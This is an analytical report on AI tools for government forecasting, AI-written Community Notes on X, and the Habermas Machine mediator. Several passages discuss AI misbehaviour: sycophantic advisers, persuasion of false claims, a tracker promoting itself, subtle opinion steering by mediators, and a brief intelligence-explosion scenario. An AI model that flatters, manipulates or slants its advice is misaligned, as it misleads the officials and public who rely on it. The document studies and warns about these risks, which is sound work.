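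Some AI tools have reached the centre of government. In November 2025 the Incubator for AI piloted Parlex, which helps officials analyse parliamentary debates, questions and committee papers. The Incubator also reports a rollout of what appears to be the same tool to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office that month, and more than 700 active users. Parlex could help an adviser anticipate objections to a bill, but the adviser would still have to judge whether the bill is a good idea.

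In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 reported uses of AI in 2025, up 69% in a year. Many streamline office work, while others support benefits, healthcare and law enforcement. Brookings also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. That would be a very high-stakes use, but the report doesn't show whether Claude influenced the decision to attack.

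A department could measure how much AI advice influences its staff. Officials would record their probability for an event, see the AI's forecast, and record a revised probability. Suppose an official starts at 40%, sees a forecast of 70% and moves to 50%. If the event happens, the official's Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.25. Over a few hundred questions, the department would learn how far its staff follow the AI's forecasts and whether following them makes staff more accurate.

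### Barriers and how to lower them

Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government was falling behind companies in using AI and would probably fall further behind. She found no single measure that would increase adoption across the government, so she looked for measures aimed at particular obstacles. The table combines her suggestions with others drawn from the experience with Consult.

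| Barrier | How it delays use | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Agencies buy and approve the same system separately | Let one agency's approval count elsewhere, and write standard contracts |
| Security clearance | Developers need vetting, and the software needs an approved place to run | Clear a small team and prepare the hosting in advance |
| Data access | Each department needs its own agreement and privacy assessment | Write shared templates, and test on invented data first |
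| Staff skill | Few officials can choose, test or manage AI tools | Hire specialists faster and give existing staff time to experiment |
| Legal liability | Officials are unsure which duties they can leave to software | Get legal advice early and keep records of human checks |
| Reputation | A failure hurts an official more than a success helps | Start with low-stakes uses, publish evaluations and get leaders' support |

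Consult avoided much of the procurement problem because the government built it and offers it to departments free of charge, but departments now have to wait for one small team. Most American agencies rely on outsiders to get a tool into full use. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported who did the work.

AI tools can reach officials faster through software that a government already buys. The Incubator's earlier chatbot, Redbox, helped more than 5,000 officials at its peak. The Incubator stopped developing it once companies such as Microsoft offered similar tools within products that officials already used, often under existing contracts. A forecasting tool that works inside one of those products might reach officials sooner than a better one that needs a new contract.

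Security and data protection paperwork is easier to prepare in advance. DSIT requires all Incubator staff to have security clearance, and each department that uses Consult must complete its own data protection assessment. A team building a forecaster for government could start on both while still testing it on public questions.

Skilled staff take longer to find. Brookings found that about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical job advertisements posted by the US government since 2016 mentioned AI. The government hired more AI specialists in 2024, but cuts in 2025 may have driven some of them out, because new employees are easier to dismiss. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings it was important to have a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment.

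Legal doubts affect even a tool as simple as Consult. Officials must ensure that all responses are properly read and considered, and DSIT was still working out with lawyers how AI fits into that. Liability for strategic advice would be harder to settle. If a minister rejects an AI flood forecast and the flood comes, the record could be embarrassing in an inquiry. Ministers may therefore prefer not to ask for forecasts, unless rules set in advance let them disagree as long as they give a reason.

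Public distrust adds to officials' caution. In a 2024 survey cited by the Department for Transport, only 30% of people agreed they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

### How much delay there is to recover

Adopting a tool early can save at most the usual delay between its release and its official use. Nobody seems to track this delay systematically, but a few dates give a rough range.

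| Case | Starting point | Wide availability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, which digitises planning documents | Developed in May 2025 | All English local authorities, May 2026 | 12 months |
| Consult | First live test in February 2025 | All central departments, from 2027 | At least 23 months |
| A US agency that needs new money in its budget | The tool's release | The start of the budget year | 18 to 30 months |

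The last row follows from the American budget process, in which planning starts 18 months before the money becomes available. A tool released just before planning starts has to wait that long for funding, and one released just afterwards waits up to a year longer. Agencies can sometimes avoid the wait by applying to a central fund for technology projects, though critics find the application process difficult.

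Both British tools succeeded, so the typical delay is probably longer than theirs. Many tools never get beyond a trial. Among American uses whose stage was known, nearly 60% were still in a pilot or an earlier phase.

Some of the delay is worth keeping, because testing improved Consult. Reviewers in the Scottish test marked 14% of answers as containing a theme that wasn't on the list. The figure was 4.5% in the later benefits test, after the Incubator had changed how officials choose themes. The consultations were different, but a department that had adopted Consult everywhere in early 2025 would probably have missed more of what people wrote.

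A reasonable guess is that preparation could bring official use forward by 6 to 12 months in a department that wants the tool, provided it has security-cleared staff, approved hosting and a standard data agreement in place before the tool arrives. Most of the other measures would save less time, because progress in AI models does little to shorten approvals. Preparation may save hardly any time in an AI company, where managers can try a new model the day it is ready.

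Vaintrob worries that slow adoption now will lead to rushed adoption in a crisis, when agencies cut corners on security and testing. She suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join government at short notice. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that whatever these teams brought would still need the same approvals, procurement and training. This is a good argument for letting officials practise with a tool before a crisis, even on minor questions.

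### Could good advisers prevent an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would do the same in turn, possibly too fast for people to keep control. Some people in AI safety hope that good AI advisers would prevent this. If the danger is real, an adviser that reasons well should detect it and warn the companies and governments that consult it. If enough of them trust the advice, they could agree to stop or slow AI development.

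Finnveden gives some support to the first half of this argument. He thinks most powerful people don't want AI to take over and that most of the risk comes from avoidable mistakes. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, he would cut his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by more than half. He also suggests that people are more willing to invest in a powerful method of finding the truth before they know it will contradict them. A company might agree today to consult an independent adviser before every major training run, but refuse once the adviser had recommended cancelling one.

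The argument depends on the adviser being both honest and competent. AI companies train the advisers and would lose money if the advisers recommended stopping, so a company might train such warnings away, or produce a sycophantic adviser without meaning to. The adviser's competence is also doubtful, because models improve fastest where they get plenty of feedback, and nobody can provide thousands of examples of intelligence explosions. Making models much better at learning from a few examples might help, but it could also speed up the explosion.

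Even perfect advice might not be enough. Suppose two companies' advisers agree on the following risks of catastrophe (invented figures):

- 1% if neither company races ahead
- 10% if only one does
- 12% if both do.

A company that races while its rival holds back adds nine percentage points of risk, and its adviser may well tell it to stop. If the rival is already racing, the company adds only two points by racing too, and the adviser could honestly recommend it for the sake of profit or influence. Both companies could therefore follow sound advice and still end up with the highest risk. To avoid this, they would need a way to commit to stopping together and to check that the other had stopped.

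Pessimistic advice could also discourage them from trying. The AI forecasters mentioned earlier gave a US-China treaty to slow down AI almost no chance. If both governments trusted such a forecast and dropped the talks, they would help make it come true. In a footnote, Forethought suggests that this will be a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters very highly, but advisers could prevent an intelligence explosion only if people trusted them that much.

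Better advice might still help a government that is undecided, or companies that would all prefer to stop if they knew the others agreed about the danger. It seems unwise to rely on better advice for more than that.

### Losing the habit of judgment

Forethought warns of "epistemic dependency", in which people who rely on AI tools gradually lose their ability to reason critically. The Consult evaluations show how this reliance could begin, though they don't measure whether reasoning declines. Reviewers in Scotland wanted to stop checking every answer and advised other departments to trust the AI's themes more. That advice was sensible for this tool, but if every department follows it for years, few officials may still be able to draw up a list of themes themselves or notice when the software has missed one.

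Officials can guard against missed themes with little effort by routinely reading a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain a particular argument, an official who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an argument that only one person in a thousand makes, the same chance requires reading about 3,000. Some of these rare arguments may be the most valuable, since a consultation isn't a vote and one engineer may have spotted a flaw that everyone else missed. During the water review, the team also read responses from important organisations in detail.

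Officials should write down their own forecast before they see the AI's, as in the trial described above. This keeps them in practice and shows whether their judgment is getting worse. A department could also withhold the AI's forecast on a random tenth of questions and accept slightly worse decisions on them.

Existing safeguards may not cover this kind of dependence. US agencies must take extra precautions when AI forms "the principal basis" for an important outcome. An AI tool whose forecasts officials always consider, but never formally have to follow, might not qualify. Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 records and found that agencies had removed 32 uses from the higher-risk category, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

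The danger is greater when AI replaces officials. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that if AI takes over work in the military, intelligence and law enforcement, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Anyone speeding up government adoption should therefore favour tools that inform officials over tools that act in their place.

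### Persuasive advice that is wrong

An AI adviser may persuade officials even when it is wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither result depends on the AI's arguments being accurate, and an adviser with the same skill could talk a minister into a bad policy. In that case, adopting the system earlier would bring the harm forward.

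Finnveden proposes comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true claims with how well it can persuade them of any claim. A team could test this by making an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible about events over the next few months, then seeing whether the people it advises notice. If those people make terrible forecasts, they shouldn't trust the same kind of adviser on questions about the next decade, when nobody can check the answers in time. A simpler test is to ask people factual questions about a subject before and after they discuss it with the AI. If their answers get worse, the AI is misleading them, even if nobody intended it to.

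For early use in government, it seems much safer for an AI tool to give officials a probability, the main evidence and the forecaster's past scores than to advise them through a long conversation, even if they enjoy the conversation more. Officials can check that information, whereas a long conversation with a charming chatbot gives the AI many more chances to find an argument that persuades a particular official.

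## Complementary tooling: AI-written notes in a public rating system

People who read AI-written claims on social media usually have no basis for deciding whether to trust them, unlike an official who can see an AI forecaster's past scores. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), gives these readers some protection. X was already running it before AI models could write good corrections.

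On X, volunteers write short notes, with sources, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and if the ratings meet the system's standard, X displays the note beneath the post. Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. By May 2026 they were writing about half of the notes on display, but only people can rate notes.

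### How the rating algorithm works

The pilot version displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. As Mohammadi (2026) describes, volunteers then tended to favour notes by people on their own political side. X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

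predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The algorithm uses only data on who rated which note and how, with no information about anyone's politics. It chooses the values that best reproduce those ratings. If one group keeps liking notes that another group dislikes, the algorithm assigns the two groups opposite viewpoints. A note appears only if its quality term is above a threshold.

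Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is 0.4, and all the raters are equally lenient, so the leniency term is zero.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Note quality | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.3 | 0 |

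Note A would win a simple vote. But the formula has to account for both camps' ratings of it:

- larger camp: 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.4) = 0.9
- smaller camp: 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × 0.4) = 0.1

The viewpoint term accounts for most of note A's support, so note A's quality score is only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2 (invented, like the other figures), X would display only note B.

The real algorithm also applies a penalty that pulls every note's quality towards zero, so a good note stays hidden if few people rate it. If the penalty has a strength of 10 and the other terms stay fixed, a note with n ratings keeps n / (n + 10) of its quality. Note B would score 0.1 after 5 ratings and 0.25 after 50.

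The algorithm rewards agreement between camps, not accuracy, so it could favor a note that repeats a mistake both camps believe over one that is entirely correct. There is some evidence that notes both camps agree on are usually accurate. One study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate, but it covered only that subject and was done before AI writers were introduced.

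### What X had already built

Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes, proposed in 2025 that both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in the system comes from who rates the notes, so people could still trust it if AI wrote some of them.

AI developers could build on a system that already worked. X's users request notes on particular posts, which gives AI writers posts to check, and successful notes appear where people are already reading. Developers also get a lot of feedback. The LMCA dataset of philosophical arguments has 2,140 expert ratings, whereas *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) analysed 35.5 million ratings by volunteers. The volunteers' ratings are much cruder, but nobody had to pay for them. Raters also usually prevent bad notes from being displayed, so developers can test a mediocre AI writer without misleading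 many people.

Li and colleagues also suggested training AI writers on the ratings. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a note, and the expected quality term calculated from those predictions would be the reward. They recognised that this could teach an AI to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. They also worried that AI might produce more notes than people could rate, and that human writers might lose interest. To help raters spot errors, they proposed having one AI argue against a note and another defend it.

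X's entry rules address some of these problems. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in detail. A new AI writer first submits 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must pass a model's check that they address the post's claims without adding opinion.

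After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4%, so an AI that only matched that average could publish about five notes a day.

Of the 65 AI accounts that started the tests, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 are still active.

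### An early AI writer

One of the first AI writers had funding from the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that was running a 12-week fellowship for people building AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, explains how it worked in September 2025:

1. X sends the program a post on which enough users have requested a note.
2. Perplexity, an AI search service, looks for relevant articles and summarises them.
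3. Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the post needs correcting and drafts a note.
4. The program opens the linked page and checks that it supports the note.
5. Further filters reject notes on sarcastic posts, notes that make only trivial corrections, and notes claiming that something did not happen.

The last filter was necessary because the model tended to deny events after seeing only a few search results. Young's instructions use the example of a rumour that President Trump had died. A good note claims only what its source supports, so it reports that he was seen golfing on 29 August 2025 and links to the Reuters story, instead of calling the rumour false.

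Young called the AI note writer mediocre, but people had seen its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. It combined existing commercial models with a few prompts. Community Notes provided the audience and filtered out most of the failed notes.

### Are the AI notes any good?

The simplest comparisons between AI and human notes give opposite answers.

| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
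|---|---|---|---|
| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

Purnell compared all human notes with all AI notes. This favours AI, because AI writers received only posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about posts that few raters would see. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared notes from its own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. Human notes had an advantage here because they were usually written first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

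To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then had an average quality of 0.21, against 0.18 for human notes, a small but statistically significant gap. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated AI notes as more helpful on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. AI notes did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

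AI writers have become faster since then. During Li and Bakker's test, AI writers received a post only after enough users had flagged it. By June 2026, the best AI writers had access to the largest feed, which included posts that a single user had questioned, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post was true. The typical post in this feed was three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed. Community Writer, an AI writer run by X's staff, published the first note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes and neither deleted theirs.

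Community Writer also works on a much larger scale. All AI accounts together wrote about 8,100 notes in February 2026, while Community Writer alone submitted notes on nearly 39,000 posts in four weeks of June. About 9% of those posts displayed one of its notes. That is half the rate Purnell found for earlier AI notes, so expansion may have made the average note less likely to be displayed.

Even so, Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If AI wrote 52% of them, which was Community Writer's share in June, the number written by people had fallen by only about 11%. AI therefore seems to have added many more notes than it displaced.

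Much of the gain from AI-written notes comes from using raters' time better. Most of the 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 were never published, according to Fortune's *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (2025). Purnell found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each note that was displayed, compared with 908 for human writers. Community Writer deletes its own notes when the early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings, so that volunteers don't waste time on them.

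Miller and colleagues work for the company that owns X, so they are assessing their own product, and some of their interpretations are generous. For example, no person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note. They take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but in many cases volunteers may never have seen the post.

### Effects on false posts and errors in the notes

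Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found an average reduction of 62%. Both studies examined the system before AI writers joined, and I know of no similar measurement for AI notes alone.

Speed matters because a note can't undo earlier reposts. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note. If the note appears after 7,000 of them and cuts the rest by 46%, it prevents 1,380. If it appears after 4,000, it prevents 2,760.

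Less is known about how often AI notes are wrong. In Li and Bakker's test, raters judged 1.1% of AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes, and in Purnell's data, raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. But raters can only penalize errors they notice. One of Community Writer's two writing models was specially trained on what people previously found helpful, which is similar to the training Li and colleagues warned might produce persuasive mistakes. Experts could find out whether displayed notes contain such mistakes by regularly checking a random sample against the evidence.

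For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who thought AI note writers could support their work but not replace it. That seems right for now, because professionals can call a witness or spend a week on one claim, while the AI writers mostly rely on what is already online.

### The time saved by having the system ready

X launched the Community Notes pilot in January 2021 and began displaying notes beneath posts 22 months later, in November 2022. Eight months after their first note, AI writers were producing about half of all displayed notes. If X had started building the rating system only when AI writers were ready, in September 2025, and had taken just as long, AI-written notes would not have appeared beneath posts until about July 2027.

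A company starting now could move faster because X has published its algorithm, but it would still have to recruit raters from opposing camps and collect enough ratings to estimate their viewpoints. A reasonable guess is that X's already having a rating system brought AI-written notes into public use 12 to 24 months sooner. This is one of the largest time savings among the levers considered so far, and it came from work X had done for other reasons.

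AI-written notes mainly help readers who would not have thought to ask a chatbot about a post. Anyone who doubts a post can already ask Grok about it, so the notes add less for people who would have done that anyway.

If X had let AI writers in a year earlier, useful AI notes would probably have arrived only a few months sooner. Li and colleagues cite 2024 research in which an automated system sometimes matched human notes, but Young's AI writer was still mediocre in September 2025, even with a newer model.

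### What other epistemic tools lack

Forethought would like to see "community notes for everything", which would add context to misleading content well beyond one social network. It also sketches several tools that nobody has built a comparable system for yet.

Provenance tracing would let a reader select a claim and see where it came from and how strong the evidence is. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of small firms in one city have tried an AI tool. A press release omits "in one city", a newspaper omits "small", and someone posts that 40% of firms use AI. A model can try to trace these versions backwards, but it has to guess which one the writer relied on. If publishers attached a machine-readable record of sources to each claim, the model could follow the links and show where each qualification disappeared. Publishers would have to agree on a format, and they could start before the models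 improve.

Reliability tracking would show how often a public figure had been right about a subject, and would add a warning if their record was bad. This needs an agreed list of what each person said, a rule for vague statements and a way to appeal. Without appeals, even a fairly accurate AI checker could do a lot of damage. Suppose a politician makes 200 factual claims, 10 of which are false, and the checker correctly judges about 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. It would flag nine or ten false claims and nine or ten true ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

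Counting Community Notes wouldn't give a fair record of people's mistakes. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, so a famous person's mistakes are far more likely to get a visible note than an obscure person's. A fair record would have to sample statements independently of how many people saw them.

Open audit trails let outsiders check how a tool reached its conclusions. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes every step taken by an AI note writer that covers American politics, including where it rejects posts. Because X publishes its notes and ratings, Purnell and others could study AI writers without the company's permission. Meta and TikTok have copied the programme but don't publish their data in the same way, according to Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes*.

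These tools also need to appear where people will see them. A Community Note sits beneath the post, and readers can take it in quickly. A provenance tool that people must open in a separate window will reach far fewer readers, however accurate it is. Its developers may therefore need a deal with a browser maker or a news site more than they need a better model.

### How a bad tool could become entrenched

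Forethought's central concern about misinformation trackers is trust lock-in. If millions of people rely on an early tracker to settle what is true, it will have enormous influence and could be very hard to replace with a better one, even if it doesn't deserve their trust.

A political group might build a supposedly neutral tracker that applies stricter standards to the group's opponents. Forethought thinks a more likely problem is a mediocre commercial product that arrives before anything better. Its owner would have a strong incentive to make it promote itself and criticise competing products. Users who asked which fact-checker to trust would hear that they already had the best one, and might never see the evidence that would change their minds.

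Forethought's main remedy is to make epistemic tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work and measure how they behave. People who dispute whether a tracker is biased could then examine its records instead of relying on its reputation. For example, an auditor could submit matching false claims about both parties and compare how often the tracker flags each party's. Developers who expect such tests would have less reason to build a slanted tool.

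It also favors developers who don't depend on profit, engagement or political influence, because developers make many small design choices that users never see. Independent developers who can't afford to build the best tools could still publish evaluations of tools built by others.

Forethought doubts that delay would help, since some tool will be first anyway. If careful developers wait, that tool may come from people who worry less about misleading anyone. This is a good argument against delaying tools whose mistakes outsiders can detect. It is weaker for tools that answer philosophical questions, which Forethought itself fears people may adopt before anyone can tell whether they help. For those tools, working out how to evaluate them first seems wiser than rushing to gain users.

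Community Notes shows the value and limits of openness. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* used X's public data to show how concentrated the writing had become in the first three weeks of May 2026. It warned that the bots' choice of topics and languages reflects how their makers set them up. By June, X's own Community Writer accounted for 52% of displayed notes. It must meet the same entry rules and quotas as competing bots, and its code and prompts are public. But an auditor can't tell from the prompts how the special training changed the model, and the same company runs the platform, the rating system and the dominant writer.

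Human raters are the main safeguard, and they could leave. Human writers were already leaving before AI writers arrived. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* found that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, but only 44% of those who started in late 2024. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research in which requests, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though this doesn't prove that Grok caused the decline. If the remaining raters were mostly people who liked AI notes, AI writers trained on their ratings could entrench a style that the wider public had never endorsed.

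X is trying another way to keep people involved. Since February 2026 it has been testing Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### Do people want to check?

Better tools help people only when they are trying to find out what is true, and much of the time they aren't. They may share a post because it is funny or supports their side, without caring much whether it is accurate. A provenance tool that gives one-click access to the original evidence doesn't help readers who don't open it.

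Community Notes partly avoids this problem because it needs only a few curious people. In June 2026, about 24,000 posts a day entered the largest feed because at least one user had questioned them. These posts accounted for about 8% of all views on X. One person's question could therefore lead to a note that reached thousands of readers who hadn't questioned the post themselves.

Notes can also influence the people who write the posts. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that a note raised the odds of the author deleting a misleading post by 103%. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, about 18% would do so after a note. Public track records might work similarly. Few voters would look up a politician's record, but a politician who expected journalists to quote it might take more care.

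The system depends on volunteers who care about accuracy, so neither effect would help much if hardly anyone did. Anyone who wants these tools used sooner should therefore test early whether people will use them without being paid or reminded. A few hundred people with a rough provenance tool in their browsers would be enough for a first trial. If most of them have stopped opening it after a month, a better model probably won't bring them back, and the developers should try to put the information where people already read.

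## Coordination tools: an AI mediator for groups that disagree

Community Notes can correct a politician who misquotes the prison statistics, but people who accept the same statistics may still disagree about how many people a country should send to prison. They then need a decision most of them can live with. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for such disagreements on several thousand people in Britain. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

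The experiments were run in 2023 on models that were already becoming outdated, so a system built today could probably do better. They are still an unusually well-measured test of a coordination tool, and they combined data collected for the purpose, post-training and scaffolding.

### How the Habermas Machine works

About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never speak to each other.

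1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, on average about 65 words.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few statements for the group.
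5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the one that wins.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes.

The second model learned from people's real rankings. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

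P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose two people want a one-sided statement and three want a compromise, which the system has drafted in three slightly different wordings. If those three people each prefer a different wording, the one-sided statement gets the most first-choice votes. But the Schulze method compares statements in pairs, and every wording of the compromise beats the one-sided statement by three votes to two.

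### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus when the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statement against a human mediator's | 439 | Participants preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
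| Revised statement against the original | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time |
| Agreement after AI mediation | The same 1,692 | Up by 6 to 9 percentage points |
| Agreement after only rating each other's opinions | 372 | No significant change |

The AI's lead over the human mediators was modest. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjusting for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The practical advantage is speed, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

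Agreement here means the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so an 80% to 20% split is 60 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side usually adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is like one person in 25 switching. The share of unanimous groups rose more noticeably, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set of experiments.

Views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator who consults everyone privately, whether or not the mediator is an AI.

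An AI mediator could also reach agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the team measured how closely each statement matched the opinions on either side. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. The weight rose to about 36% in the statements written after the criticisms. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

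Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly, in three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted AI statements had caused the shifts. They found a positive link that wasn't statistically significant, so a small bias is still possible.

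### The part that did the work

The team removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated election (steps 3 and 4) mattered most. The election depends on predicting people's rankings, which required training data. That data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. Each person spent about an hour, for a total of roughly 2,500 hours.

With this data, a small, dated model predicted preferences better than a large, up-to-date one with no special training. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up essay by members of the team, attributes this mainly to the human preference data. The larger model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, and the team had finished collecting its data in August 2023. The data therefore put the Habermas Machine at least six months ahead of where general progress alone would have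 put it.

Hardly anyone benefited from that lead, because the paper and the data came out in October 2024, 14 months after data collection ended. The data may also no longer help, since current general models may predict rankings well without it. Because the data is public, a small team could test this with few resources.

### Critics and successors

Later work has mostly criticised the design, reused the data or built something related. No one seems to have independently repeated the main experiment yet.

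*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that participants' rankings show only that they liked the statements. A group can be satisfied with a vague sentence without anyone having thought harder about the question. The paper suggests testing whether people have integrated their perspectives. One version of the test checks whether people who share the same reasons have also come to prefer the same policies, which pleasant wording alone wouldn't achieve.

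Another objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts the critic Volpe's point that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a group statement can also record disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A statement like this could set the agenda for the next discussion.

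*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes another design, *Generative Social Choice*, which produces several statements that together represent the group instead of one statement for everyone. For 100 people and five statements, the system writes a statement, finds the 20 people who support it most, counts them as satisfied, and writes the next statement for those who remain. A minority of 20 with a shared view can get a statement of its own. This suits a consultation, where officials want to know the range of opinion, better than a negotiation that has to end in one text.

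Bias could also matter more with long-term use than in a one-hour experiment. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who form their opinions through a biased AI over a long period. A mediator might tilt each statement too slightly for anyone to notice, but people then start from the tilted position when they write their next opinions, and the mediator tilts those too. The test for slant in the virtual assembly would not have detected this, because the participants discussed each question only once.

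A system that tries to please 1,000 people at once may produce a statement too bland to be useful, and nobody can easily check that it hasn't invented some of the opinions. The follow-up essay suggests splitting the group into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect every stage. But with simple majority votes at each stage, 216 people could outvote the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A mediator that gives weight to minorities reduces this danger, but organisers should still assign people to tables at random.

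Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however fast the mediator is, people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to have AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That saves time, but the people themselves may learn nothing from the exchange, which would make their views less likely to change.

Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. Participants responded to the idea of AI without seeing what it produced, so a good demonstration might change some minds.

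### The wait for official use

The Habermas Machine doesn't seem to have been used officially yet. The closest well-dated case is Deliberation.io, a platform that Washington, D.C.'s technology office built with researchers from MIT and Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, the partners announced it on 1 July 2025 and used it at a public meeting on AI two weeks later. The platform asks each participant Socratic questions, lets participants vote on each other's comments, and selects a representative range of views, but it doesn't draft a statement for everyone to endorse.

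After four months, the city was still testing the platform with a single question: how far should its government support AI innovation? StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* quotes officials who say it helped them understand residents' views, but gives no participant total and mentions no policy that changed as a result. The city doesn't check that participants live there, because it also wants to hear from commuters. That is reasonable for gathering ideas, but would be a weakness if the city used the results to make decisions.

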